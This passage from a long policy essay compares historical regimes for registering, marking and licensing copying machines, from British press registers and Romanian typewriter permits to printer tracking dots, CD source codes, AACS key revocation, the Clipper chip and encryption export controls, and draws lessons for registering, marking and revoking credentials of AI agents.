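Britain and Romania both required owners to report a machine to a local authority, and both governments hoped to find the people behind hostile political papers. But the Romanian police reportedly judged an applicant's politics before issuing a permit, which British clerks did not have to do. This difference mattered most to people like Bartha who had written nothing, because the authorities could punish or refuse them without proving they had done any harm.

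British printers could also complain in public. In a petition that Martin presented on 4 March 1811, they said that they accepted the regulations "without repining" and asked for relief from the ruinous fines. By 5 April the attorney general had agreed to a limit. A Romanian who wanted to type a petition against the 1983 decree would have needed a registered typewriter, and could have expected the police to investigate everyone who signed it.

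The two governments also differed in how they treated the people they found. British governments prosecuted printers for sedition and libel, sometimes harshly, but juries heard libel cases and newspapers could criticise ministers. The Romanian government often treated criticism itself as the offence. A more accurate Romanian register would have made the system worse by helping the police find more people who had only expressed an opinion.

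The machines also differed, which makes the comparison less exact. A press in 1799 usually belonged to a business that wanted customers to know its address, so a county register revealed little that wasn't already public. Many typewriters were in private homes, and the police could use a list of their owners to identify households able to produce leaflets. A register of companies that sell AI agents would be closer to the British list, while a register of everyone who runs an agent at home would be closer to the Romanian one. That would be true even if a democratic government set it up for good reasons, because a later government would inherit the names.

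Britain's experience also shows how long an emergency register can last. Martin told the Commons in 1811 that the societies that had prompted the 1799 Act no longer existed. Another reformer, Sir Samuel Romilly, complained that "The cause was temporary; the effect unfortunately was permanent." Printers had to keep registering until 1869. Unlike the Licensing Act, the 1799 Act had no expiry date, so reformers had to persuade Parliament to spend time on a law that hardly anyone enforced. Ayrton's attempt in 1859 came ten years before the repeal. A legislature that sets up a register of agents soon after an alarming incident could avoid this by making the register expire unless it votes to keep it.

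## Marks that trace a copy to the machine that made it

The Romanian police relied on accidental wear in the letters to match leaflets to typewriters, so they needed a sample from every machine. Manufacturers designed some later machines to put a code, called a trace mark, on everything they produce. An investigator can read the mark from the copy without having inspected the machine. Unlike a device that blocks copying, a trace mark does not limit what the machine can copy.

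A trace mark, like the number 41 on the printer's sheets, can link two copies to the same machine, but finding the machine's owner also requires a register of owners. Makers of colour printers added such codes quietly and kept their own customer records. For compact discs, several governments made the code part of a licence.

### Yellow dots on colour prints

Many colour laser printers and copiers add a pattern of faint yellow dots to each page. In 2005 researchers working with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, decoded the pattern used by Xerox's DocuColor series. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains that the printer repeats a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows over the whole page. The dots are hard to see in white light but look black in blue light.

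Each column except the first stands for a number. Below the top row, its seven positions are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number is the sum of the values marked with a dot. If a printer's serial number is 00654321, four columns contain 00, 65, 43 and 21. The column for 65 has dots at 64 and 1. Other columns give the date and time of printing.

The top row and the first column are for checking. If a column has an even number of dots, the printer adds one at the top to make the total odd, so the column for 65 gets a third dot. It does the same for each row, using the first column. If dirt hides one dot, one row and one column will have even totals, and the missing dot is where they cross.

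Seth Schoen of EFF told Tom's Hardware that, given two pages, he could tell whether they came from the same printer and which was printed first. He didn't need a list of owners to do this. According to a separate EFF paper, the manufacturer or the police had to combine the code with customer information to find a name. Those records might not include someone who paid cash in a shop or bought the printer second-hand.

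Manufacturers introduced the dots without a public law requiring them. Xerox began using them around the mid-1980s to calm fears that people would counterfeit money on its colour copiers, according to a PC World article of November 2004. Other manufacturers followed. According to FindLaw's *Printers and Privacy*, the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, devised a programme and the government asked companies to join it. The dots come from a chip that an owner apparently can't remove without breaking the printer.

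Printer companies had no duty to tell their customers about the marks. The PC World article *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents* made the practice widely known about twenty years after it began. EFF then asked the public for test pages, received hundreds, and announced in October 2005 that it had broken the Xerox code. Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code.

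The Secret Service maintained that it used the codes only to investigate counterfeiting. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* objected that no law limited the government to that use. EFF lawyer Lee Tien compared the people at risk to Russian samizdat writers, who also needed paper that nobody could trace. EFF had no example of such abuse in the United States, but its objection did not depend on one, because a later government could use the same dots for another purpose without asking a legislature or changing any printers.

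### What the dots have achieved

In the most systematic study, Timo Richter and Stephan Escher of the Technical University of Dresden analysed 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found types of pattern that nobody had previously described (TU Dresden, *Yellow dots identify printers*, 2018). There were four formats in all, according to Sophos News (2018). The researchers wrote software that decodes the patterns automatically, so anyone with a scanner could now read a code that Xerox had once presented as readable only by the Secret Service.

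There is less evidence of how much the dots help the police. A Secret Service spokesman said in 2005 that copiers and printers produced 56% of counterfeit currency, up from 1% ten years earlier, according to the newspaper column *Privacy worries?*. The marks were in use throughout that decade, so they evidently didn't deter everyone. But printers were also becoming cheaper and more common, and a mark that few people know about can help the police catch counterfeiters even if it doesn't deter them. The Dutch authorities used a similar system to track counterfeits.

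The best-known case involving printer dots is that of Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor who leaked a classified report to a news site in 2017. The published copy contained dots showing when it was printed and on which device. Sophos News says the dots "may have been one of many clues" leading to Winner's arrest. The dots survived publication, but investigators may not have needed them, because an employer that logs its staff's printing can use those logs to find the people who printed a document.

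### Codes on compact discs

Disc codes were never secret. They are large enough to read with the naked eye, and factories knew why they were there. Philips, the electronics company, and IFPI, the international federation of the recording industry, developed the code and called it the Source Identification Code, or SID code.

A compact disc factory uses a laser to record the music on a glass master. It then uses the master to make a metal stamper, which goes into a mould and presses thousands of plastic copies. *Optical disc manufacturing*, Crimson Ceremony's guide for collectors, explains that a mastering code, which begins with an L, identifies the laser recorder, and a mould code identifies where the disc was pressed. Investigators need both codes because one company sometimes makes the master and another presses the discs.

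The *Source Identification Code regulations* (2001) from Taiwan's intellectual property office (TIPO) show how a government can link the code on a disc to a named person. A factory had to etch its code into the metal of the mould, so that every disc carried "IFPI" and four or five characters near the centre, each at least half a millimetre high. To get a code, the factory had to submit its disc licence and the identity card of the person responsible, so an official who read the code on a pirate disc could look up that person.

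Since the code is in the mould, each production line marks its own discs, and one factory can have several codes. MusicBrainz's *CD Manufacturing and Matrix Guide* warns that factories change their names and inherit codes from one another. So unless somebody keeps the list up to date, a disc's code may lead to a company that no longer exists.

By 2002 more than 80% of the world's CD plants had adopted the code, according to Philips figures published by CDRinfo. When the music industry asked the European Commission to make it compulsory, a spokesman replied that record companies could require it in their own contracts, CDRinfo reported. This is a reasonable answer for factories that want record companies as customers, but factories that work for pirates don't need those contracts.

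### Licensed factories in Hong Kong

Hong Kong had many factories of the second kind. The Los Angeles Times' *CD Piracy Ring in Hong Kong Is Busted; 19 Held* reports that a crackdown in mainland China had driven pirates across the border. Analysts estimated that Hong Kong's capacity for pirate discs rose from 60 million to 400 million a year in about twelve months. In April 1998 anti-corruption officers raided one syndicate and seized equipment for 41 production lines and almost 8 million discs. They also charged a senior customs official with tipping off pirates before raids.

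The Prevention of Copyright Piracy Ordinance took effect a month later. Its current text, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes, combines a licence, a register and a trace mark:

- Nobody may manufacture optical discs without a licence, which lasts at most three years and covers only the premises it names.
- The commissioner of customs gives each licensee a code, keeps a register that the public can inspect, and can refuse or revoke a licence.
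- The licensee must put the code on every disc. Forging a code carries the same penalty as manufacturing without a licence: up to HK$500,000 and two years in prison for a first offence.
- Customs officers may enter licensed premises at any reasonable time without a warrant, take sample discs and copy business records. If the staff don't let them in immediately, they may break in.
- To search other premises, officers need a magistrate's warrant, unless the delay could let someone destroy evidence or a warrant is impractical for another reason.

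Officials used the code to find the factory, and the factory's records to find its customer. APEC's *Effective Practices for Regulations Related to Optical Disc Production* (2003), a paper the United States submitted to a forum of Pacific economies, says that effective laws made licensees keep records of their orders and check that customers had the right to copy the material. It argues that supervising factories is simpler than bringing a copyright case. An inspector can see at once that a disc has no code, while a prosecutor has to prove who owned the music and who copied it.

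Most factories could comply. Lee's *Pirate compact disc factories 'eliminated'* reported that just after the grace period ended in August 1998, officials had received 60 applications, approved 48 and rejected one. The headline's claim was premature, because a year later customs officers found a large hidden factory at Lau Fau Shan, near the border, with HK$48 million worth of discs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Copyright conundrum*.

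*Commerce and Industry*, a chapter of Hong Kong's official yearbook, records 83 licensed disc factories with 500 production lines at the end of 2000. Officers seized seven unlicensed lines and 8.39 million pirate discs that year. They also acted against licensed factories involved in piracy, so a licence did not guarantee that a factory operated legally. By 2002 customs and industry groups believed they had eliminated the underground factories, according to *Foreign Trade Barriers*, a report by the US Trade Representative.

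Hong Kong Customs reports that its officers inspected licensed factories 329 times in 2003 and 321 times in 2004. A later yearbook lists 113 licensed factories. If there were about as many in 2004, officers inspected each one nearly three times that year on average. Another edition lists 119 factories and 811 lines, so the licensed industry grew under these controls. The controls may have deterred some small firms, but they didn't drive lawful manufacturing away.

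Piracy fell as well. IFPI's *Piracy Report 2000* (2000) estimates that pirate copies made up 70% of Hong Kong's music sales before 1999 and 50% in 1999. By 2003 the share was between 10% and 24%, according to IFPI's *Commercial Piracy Report* (2004). These estimates come from an industry with an interest in the subject, and its figures are not always consistent. The newspaper reported 8 million discs from the 1998 raid, but IFPI later gave the number as 22 million and then as 19 million. The direction of the change is still credible, because the US government and Hong Kong officials also reported much less piracy.

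It is harder to say how much of this was due to the codes, because raids on shops also gave pirates a reason to stop. In 1999 Hong Kong set up a task force of 185 customs officers, who raided shops as well as factories. Its courts convicted people of 2,833 copyright and related offences in 2001, and most of the convictions led to prison sentences of six to twelve months. IFPI credited the new laws and the raids on shops.

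### Pirates move to other countries

Some of the factories moved. Pirates had already left China for Hong Kong, and crackdowns in both places made Malaysia increasingly attractive to them, according to the International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), which represents American copyright industries. Malaysia passed a licensing law in 2000 and closed nine illegal plants with 21 production lines between 2001 and July 2003. Pakistan then became a major source, exporting about 230 million pirate discs in 2004. Its police closed five plants in May 2005.

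Investigators could follow the discs across borders partly because they used other evidence besides the codes. IFPI's 2004 report includes a magnified photograph of a false mould code that IFPI's laboratory had uncovered. The laboratory measured discs under a microscope and compared them with samples from known factories, much as the police compared typewritten letters. In one case, it matched 100 discs from a container in Durban, South Africa, to factories in South East Asia, which led to raids. By 2005 it had identified 198 plants in 40 countries as sources of pirate discs, according to IFPI's *The Recording Industry 2005 Commercial Piracy Report* (2005).

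According to the same report, IFPI set up a database of more than 1,000 active disc plants in 2004. Investigators used it to look up mould codes and to trace second-hand machinery between owners. An industry body had in effect built the international register that governments lacked. This was feasible because there were only about a thousand plants worldwide to track.

### Home burners and the internet

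Pirates also found a way to do without factories. A CD burner, a drive that records on blank discs, let them copy music on an ordinary computer. By 2003 it needed about three minutes for a full disc. IFPI's estimates show how quickly these copies caught up with factory discs:

| Pirate music discs sold worldwide | 1999 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed in factories | 450 million | 575 million |
| Burned on recordable discs | at least 60 million | 560 million |

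Hong Kong followed the same pattern. Its customs department reported that it had driven all large underground plants out of the territory and that pirates had turned to small workshops in industrial units and homes. In 2004 it raided 22 workshops and seized 675 burners, about 31 per workshop. Hong Kong Customs' *Customs seized 100 000 pirated optical discs* (2004) describes a raid that November on the eighteenth floor of an industrial building, where officers arrested seven people and found 42 burners. The power to enter licensed factories without a warrant did not help officers find such workshops, and they had to watch this one for a week.

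Burners also defeated the trace mark. A factory could put its mould code on blank discs, and the code stayed there when somebody burned music onto one. An investigator could still read the code, but it identified the maker of the blank disc, who might have sold millions of them lawfully, and not the pirate.

Music files on the internet had no disc. In 2000 Hong Kong's internet piracy team had only seven officers and detected six cases. By February 2007 illegal file sharing had become the first complaint about Hong Kong in IIPA's *2007 Special 301 Report* (2007). In Taiwan too, IIPA found that officials had become much better at inspecting factories and closing production lines, while disc burning and internet piracy increased.

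Authorities had been able to control factories because they were few, expensive and hard to move. China had only 34 CD factories in 1996, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hong Kong Finds Thousands Of Pirated Cds*. The seven unlicensed lines that Hong Kong seized in 2000 were worth HK$18.5 million, or about HK$2.6 million each, so losing one was costly for its owner. By IFPI's estimates, a line seized in 2004 could make 4.4 million discs a year and a burner about 28,000. Officers would therefore have had to find about 155 burners to remove as much capacity as one line, and the owners could replace them cheaply.

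Licensing made pirates give up disc presses, their most efficient machines. Pressed discs were cheap to make in large numbers and easy to export, while burning suited smaller operations that sold local artists' music. But total pirate disc sales more than doubled between 1999 and 2004, so controlling the factories limited only one source of supply.

### What a mark on an agent's actions could show

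An identifier attached to an AI agent's requests would also be a trace mark. If the July attackers had carried one, Hugging Face's staff could have sorted the 17,000 logged events by agent and put each agent's actions in order, as Schoen could with two printed pages. The staff could have done this without knowing whose agents these were. Once a register had led them to OpenAI, they could have used the company's transcripts as they would a disc factory's order book.

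Some agents would need more than one code for the same reason discs do. When one company makes a model and another runs it, a fault could lie with either. If customers of ten providers report the same fault, and all ten providers use the same model, a code for the model makes the common cause easy to find. Customers can use a code for the provider to find out whom to ask to stop the agent.

Like any identifier, the mark would not show that the owner intended an action or that the action was lawful. A licensed factory in Hong Kong, for example, could put its genuine code on a pirate disc.

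Disc factories in Hong Kong had to mark their whole output, so a locally made disc without a code was evidence of an offence. A request without an agent's code would not be evidence of an offence, because it might come from a person, as in Estonia. Marks would be more informative on services that only software uses, where a rule could require a code on every request.

A digital signature is much harder to forge than IFPI's few letters in metal. But somebody who steals the signing key can produce perfect marks, and investigators would have no worn mould to examine under a microscope. They would have to compare the marked requests with the provider's own logs to discover that the agent had never sent them.

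Marks are better suited to tracing what agents do than what they write. A bank can store an agent's identifying code with each payment, but a reader can remove the code from a pamphlet by copying the words into a new document, much as samizdat readers retyped texts. This is fortunate, because anonymous writing has a stronger claim to protection than anonymous action.

Large providers of AI agents resemble disc factories in that there are few of them and they depend on expensive data centres that can't easily move. People who run downloaded models on their own computers are more like owners of CD burners. If a government required marks only from large providers, some of the people it most wanted to trace would switch to running models on their own machines. They might give up more than the pirates did, because a burned disc plays the same music as a pressed one, while a model that fits on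 a home computer can usually do less than the largest commercial models.

A provider could also secretly add hidden marks to its agents' output at a government's private request. Criminals would find it harder to avoid a mark they didn't know about. But printer owners went about twenty years without a public debate on who could read the dots or for what purpose. Hong Kong's disc manufacturers could read the rules on codes and inspections before they applied for a licence, and officials still traced and closed illegal factories.

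## Copy limits, device keys and key escrow built into machines

The codes on compact discs helped investigators only after pirates had made their copies. Legislators and companies have also tried to build controls into machines, so that a machine checks for permission and won't work without it. Owners don't have to register or apply for anything, and no inspector has to visit them. The duty falls on manufacturers, who are much easier to find than the people who buy their products.

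### A flag against copies of copies

In the 1980s electronics companies began to develop digital audio recorders for the home. With earlier analogue recorders, each copy of a cassette had more hiss than the one it was made from, so after a long chain of copies the recording was hardly worth listening to. Digital recorders could make nearly perfect copies, even from other copies. Record companies wanted to stop this copying, while manufacturers wanted to sell recorders without being sued over what their customers did with them.

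Congress settled the dispute with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, whose text appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 101*. The Act prohibits anyone from making, importing or distributing a digital audio recorder for American consumers unless it has the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. This system relies on a flag, a few bits of data that accompany the music and show whether it is copyrighted and whether it comes from an original.

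Suppose Tom buys a CD and copies it onto digital tape. His recorder reads the flag, makes the tape and marks it as a copy. If Tom lends the tape to a friend, the friend's recorder reads the mark and will not copy the tape. Tom can still make as many tapes as he likes from the CD, and if he makes ten, there are ten copies. Without the flag, ten friends with those tapes could each make ten more, and the people who got those could do the same, for a total of 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 copies.

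The Act required manufacturers and importers to pay copyright owners a royalty of 2% of a recorder's wholesale price, normally between $1 and $8 per machine, and 3% of the price of blank media. In return, copyright owners could no longer sue consumers for copying music non-commercially on these machines. They could sue a company that sold recorders without the system for up to $2,500 per device, so a shipment of 10,000 could cost an importer $25 million. The Act also banned devices and services whose main purpose or effect was to bypass the flag.

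A copyright owner could check compliance by buying a recorder and trying to copy a copy. Nobody needed to know who owned the other recorders or what they had recorded.

### Why computers fell outside the law

The Act applies only to machines whose recording function has the "primary purpose" of copying music for private use. It exempts professional recorders, dictation machines and answering machines by name. It also does not cover general-purpose computers, because people use their disks mainly to store programs and data.

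This exemption became important when people started to keep music on computers. The MP3 format shrank a music file to about a twelfth of its original size, which made it practical to send over the internet. MP3 files also generally had no copy flag. In 1998 the Recording Industry Association of America tried to stop Diamond Multimedia from selling the Rio, a portable player that could store an hour of music from a computer. The Rio did not have the copy management system, and Diamond had not paid the royalty.

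The association lost. Writing for the appeals court in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, O'Scannlain (1999) explained that the Act covered copying from objects that contain only sounds and closely related material, such as CDs and tapes. A computer's hard disk also contains word processors and other programs, so the Act did not cover copying a song from it. The computer was not a recorder under the Act either, so it did not have to comply with the flag.

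A lower court had worried that this reading would make the law ineffective, since anyone could avoid it by passing music through a computer. O’Scannlain accepted that this might be true but found that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". A Senate report had said that the typical personal computer would not be covered.

Even a recorder that complied with the law had to treat music that arrived without a flag as an original. If Tom made ten tapes from an MP3 file, his friends' recorders would therefore accept them, and he and his friends could end up with 110 tapes before the flag blocked further copying. His computer could copy the file without limit. O'Scannlain pointed out that adding the system to the Rio would have permitted more copying than leaving it out, because the Rio could not send its files to any other device.

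The law continued to control digital tape recorders and similar machines while the public moved to computers. If Congress had extended it to computers, every computer would have had to check its files for music, even in offices that never stored any. Most MP3 files also had no flag for the check to find.

A law that required built-in limits only in products sold as AI agents would leave a similar gap. Anyone with a suitable computer can make an agent by combining a downloaded model with a program that gives it tools. To close it, legislators would have to regulate what ordinary computers may run, which is a much larger step than regulating a product.

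### Device keys

If a machine's designer ignores the flag, the machine can still read the music. Encryption is stricter, since a machine without the right key gets only meaningless data. A group of technology companies and film studios, including Sony, Microsoft and Disney, used this method to protect films on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs.

AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2006) sets out the technical rules. AACS LA, which licenses the system, supplies a set of secret device keys for each player, and a manufacturer must sign a licence to get them. The film on a disc is encrypted, and the disc also contains a key block, a list of encrypted copies of another key that the player needs to unlock the film. The player uses its device keys to decrypt one of these copies.

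If somebody extracts a player's device keys and puts them into a copying program, the licensing body can revoke those keys by issuing a new key block for future discs. None of the encrypted copies in the new block will open with the revoked keys, so neither the player nor the copying program can unlock the new films. Revocation doesn't affect existing discs, because nobody can change their key blocks.

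Many players never connect to the internet, so the system cannot rely on sending them new keys or a list of cancelled ones. It has to work with only the keys installed at the factory and the data on the disc. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech solved this problem in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* with a method called subset difference, which AACS adopted.

Their method arranges the players like competitors in a knockout tournament. With eight players, 1 and 2 form a pair, as do 3 and 4, and so on. The pairs join into two branches of four, which join into the full eight. A group is everyone in one branch except those in a smaller branch inside it. Each group has its own key, which only its members can work out.

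To revoke player 3, the licensing body includes a single encrypted copy for "all eight except 3". To revoke players 1 and 3, it needs three copies: one for player 2, one for player 4 and one for players 5 to 8. Revoking r players takes at most 2r − 1 copies, so three is the maximum for two players.

Player 3 must be able to calculate the key of every group it belongs to, but not the key of any group that excludes it. In a large system, storing all those keys separately would take millions of entries, so the player stores starting values instead. A one-way calculation turns the value for a branch into values for everything below it. For the full group of eight, player 3 stores three values: one for players 5 to 8, one for the pair 1 and 2, and one for player 4. It can calculate the key for "all eight except 7" from the first value, but it cannot calculate the key for "all eight except 3" from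 any of them. It also stores two values for its branch of four, one for its pair, and one for discs that revoke no players, for a total of seven.

With n players, each player stores ½(log₂ n)² + ½ log₂ n + 1 keys, where log₂ n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching one. With eight players, log₂ n is 3, and each player stores 4.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 7 keys. With about a million players (2²⁰, or 1,048,576), log₂ n is 20, and each player stores 200 + 10 + 1 = 211 keys, which take up about 3.4 kilobytes at 16 bytes each.

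If the licensing body revokes 1,000 of these million players, it needs at most 1,999 encrypted copies. The table compares this with two simpler methods. In one, each player has a single unique key. In the other, which Naor and colleagues also describe, groups can only be whole branches.

| Method | Keys stored in each player | Encrypted copies on the disc | Size of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key per player | 1 | 1,047,576 | 16.8 megabytes |
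| Whole branches | 21 | At most about 10,000 | 160 kilobytes |
| Subset difference | 211 | At most 1,999 | 32 kilobytes |

The number of copies needed is usually below the maximum. When Naor and colleagues simulated revoking randomly chosen players, they needed about 1.25 copies per revoked player, or 1,250 in this example. They also calculated that the three megabytes reserved on DVD Audio discs would be enough to revoke 250,000 devices, compared with about 10,000 under the method then in use.

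Refusing a revoked player therefore takes almost no effort. The player searches the key block, finds no group that includes it and stops. The licensing body doesn't need to know who owns the player or where it is.

### Leaked keys and ninety days' notice

AACS discs went on sale in 2006, and by January 2007 people were publishing keys for individual films. In February 2007 someone using the name Arnezami published a processing key, which a player calculates from its device keys as a step in unlocking a film. This one key could open every AACS disc then on sale.

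One key could do this because of how the licensing body had prepared the discs, according to *AACS* (2007), a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. All the discs the researchers had seen used the same 512 processing keys, and any one of those keys could open a disc. If the licensing body had used different sets on different discs, as the design allowed, Arnezami would have had to publish many keys, and each additional key would have helped to identify the player they came from. The single key narrowed the search only to about one in every 512 players. The researchers could not explain why the licensing body had left these features unused.

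The leaks came from programs that play discs on a computer. Such a program has to hold the key in the computer's memory while it unlocks a film. The system was meant to restrict the computer's owner, but it depended on hiding the key in memory that the owner could examine.

AACS LA, the licensing body, could have revoked the affected programs' keys at once. But the rules let a manufacturer use one set of device keys in many players, and revoking a shared set disables all of them. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) points out that law-abiding customers' players would have stopped working. AACS LA instead arranged for manufacturers to offer new keys through an online update before discs with the new key block reached the shops.

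The manufacturers' licence also entitled them to ninety days' notice. The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due on 22 May 2007, about three months after the first player key appeared online. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that customers who got the discs early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. But on 17 May, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its copying program to open the new discs. It had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until the licensing body revoked the others.

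The licensing body could revoke SlySoft's key too, but only after another ninety-day notice period. At that rate, an attacker with four unused keys could keep copying new discs for about a year. A shorter notice period would have reduced the delay, but Princeton CITP estimated that making and shipping new discs would still take at least several weeks.

Attackers opened the seventh version of the key block within five days of its release in April 2008, and the eighth on the day it came out. The ninth lasted about six months before its key became public. By August 2022 the version numbers had reached 78, although some versions never appeared on a disc. A new version doesn't necessarily revoke more device keys, so the version number doesn't show how many players were revoked.

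Revocation stopped leaked keys from opening new discs, as its designers had promised. But it did little to stop copying, because pirates needed only one working key for each new film. Once someone had unlocked the film, they could share it as an ordinary file that needed no key.

The AACS contracts are a better model for licensing AI agents than the system's results. An interim version of the licence, which appears in Law Insider's *AACS Key Expiration Sample Clauses*, lists the permitted grounds for revoking a key. These include that someone has cloned, stolen or published the key, or that a court, the National Security Agency or another competent authority has ordered the revocation. The licensing body could not revoke a key merely because a manufacturer had broken its contract.

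AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) provides a separate penalty for that. A manufacturer usually has thirty days to correct a serious breach, but one that repeatedly releases players that break the rules can lose its licence without another chance to correct the problem. It must then stop making players and return or destroy its unused keys. It does not have to do this with keys inside finished players, so the owners of those players can presumably keep watching films.

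A licence for companies that offer AI agents could make the same distinction. A regulator might bar a careless provider from taking on new customers but leave existing customers' agents running, unless those agents were dangerous. Warner's draft bill does not allow for this, since removing a provider from the register would end all its agents' right of access.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but still let the police listen in. The government would hold a spare key to every chip, an arrangement known as key escrow.

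Each Clipper chip had a serial number and a secret unit key. Two escrow agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office of the Treasury Department, would each hold one part of the unit key. Neither could work out the key from its part alone. Suppose the key is 1011. The first agent gets four random binary digits, say 0110, and the second gets 1101. To recover the key, the police compare the two parts and write 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1011. An agent with only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because all sixteen possible keys are still equally likely. The real keys had 80 binary digits.

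During a call, the chip also sent its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call, in a form that only the government could read. Police with legal authority to wiretap could find the serial number, obtain both parts of the unit key and decrypt the conversation. They did not need a register of owners, because they already knew whose line they were tapping.

Splitting the key protected callers from one dishonest official or one burglary. It offered less protection from the government as a whole, because both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch. A successful attack on both agents' key collections would also have exposed every chip at once.

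In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. The larger problem was that nobody outside the government had to use the chip. Free encryption software without spare keys was already available, and foreign companies could sell similar products even while export rules restricted American companies. Criminals who expected a wiretap had the strongest reason to choose an alternative, and law-abiding customers had little reason to pay for a phone whose calls the government could decrypt. Few private buyers wanted one, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

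### Revoking an agent's credential

An agent's credential is easier to revoke than a disc player's keys because agents usually work online. A bank can check a current list of cancelled credentials before it accepts a payment. If 1,000 out of a million agents' credentials have been cancelled, a list of their 16-byte codes takes up 16 kilobytes, about the same as the key block on a disc. An issuer can also avoid the list by making credentials expire quickly. If Maria's agent needs a new statement from its issuer every hour, the issuer can stop providing them, and a thief has at most an hour to use the last one, whereas SlySoft's key was safe from revocation for at least ninety days.

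Cancelling an agent also covers more than revoking a player key did. A leaked key still opened every disc sold before its revocation, but a bank can refuse all further requests from a cancelled agent, including requests about old accounts. The bank can't recover data the agent has already copied, just as the film industry couldn't recall unlocked films.

The owner's interests are different too. People who owned disc players often wanted to extract the keys so they could copy their films. Someone whose agent can spend their money has good reason to keep its key secret. But a fraudster may gladly lend or sell a credential, and an owner with many agents may not notice that one of them has lost its key.

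Shared keys, which many organisations already use for their agents, would recreate the problem that delayed revocation in 2007. If one of fifty agents on the same key is hijacked, the company has to stop all fifty or leave the attacker connected while it issues new keys. Giving each agent its own credential costs little and lets the company stop only the hijacked one. An attacker who has stolen credentials from several companies can still use them one at a time, as SlySoft did, so spending limits remain necessary.

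Services also have to decide how to treat a request that has no credential. Digital recorders treated music without a flag as an original, so people could get around the copy limit by using files that had lost their flags. If a hotel's website assumes that every request without a credential comes from a person, an agent that has lost its credential can still book a room.

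## Licences to make, use or export encryption

While promoting the Clipper chip at home, the US government required a licence to send strong encryption abroad. This requirement was much harder to enforce than a licence for a disc factory. Anyone with one copy of an encryption program could make a million more at no cost. A publisher could also print the program's source code, the text that programmers write, in a book.

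### Export licences in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated most encryption products as munitions, in the same legal category as missiles. Americans could make, sell and use encryption of any strength inside the United States, but they needed a licence to export it to almost any other country. Putting it on a website that foreigners could reach generally counted as exporting it.

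Officials paid most attention to the length of the encryption key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in 18 minutes, but would need more than two years for 56-bit keys and about 10²² years for 128-bit keys. From 1992 companies could export ordinary software with 40-bit keys after a quick review. Netscape therefore offered Americans a 128-bit web browser and gave most other people a 40-bit version. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a test message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using spare processing time on his institute's computers.

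The government relaxed the rules in stages:

| Date | What companies could export to most countries |
|---|---|
| From 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys, after a quick review |
| End of 1996 | 56-bit products for two years, if the company promised to develop key recovery; products of any strength that already had it |
| End of 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise; stronger ones for banks and certain other customers |
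| January 2000 | Retail products of any strength, after one review; published source code, after a notice to the government |

Key recovery would have let the authorities obtain a spare key, as Clipper did. By dropping it as a condition, the government gave up on using export licences to spread such keys. The US government's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) describes a licence requirement that, for many exports, now covered only code-breaking tools and products with an open slot into which a customer could insert different encryption. Companies still had to report some of their sales.

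### PGP and the printed page

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon reached Europe. From 1992 PGP used IDEA, a 128-bit cipher from Switzerland, so the American rules restricted the export of a method that foreigners already had.

Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone or explaining why. By then, convicting Zimmermann would not have taken any copies of PGP out of circulation.

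The government never required an export licence for printed books. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but that he needed a licence for a floppy disk with the same code. Officials argued that a disk was closer to a working machine, because a buyer could use it without typing hundreds of lines by hand. The disk did save work, but PGP's supporters showed in 1997 that the difference was small. They shipped a new version's source code to Europe as printed books, and volunteers there scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

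### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it and discuss it with other mathematicians. Officials told him he needed a licence to do so. He sued in 1995, arguing that the government was making scientists ask permission to speak.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled by two votes to one that requiring a licence for encryption source code was a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone speaks. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely, much as economists use equations. American courts accept prior restraints only with strong safeguards. The encryption rules let officials refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security, set no firm limit on how long a decision could take, and did not let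 the applicant challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge argued that source code is mostly used to control computers and that few people write it to express anything.

The court agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew its ruling in Bernstein's favour. The government then relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the judges sent the case back to a lower court without deciding it. The case ended in 2003, after the government gave assurances that it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research.

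Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. Commerce Department officials allowed him to export a textbook chapter containing a program in print, but not in electronic form. A trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that code is functional. In April 2000 another appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but still expresses something to a musician.

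The second ruling was narrow. The judges accepted that what a program can do may justify restricting it, if the government has an important interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to. They didn't decide whether the encryption rules met this test, and sent the case back because the rules had changed.

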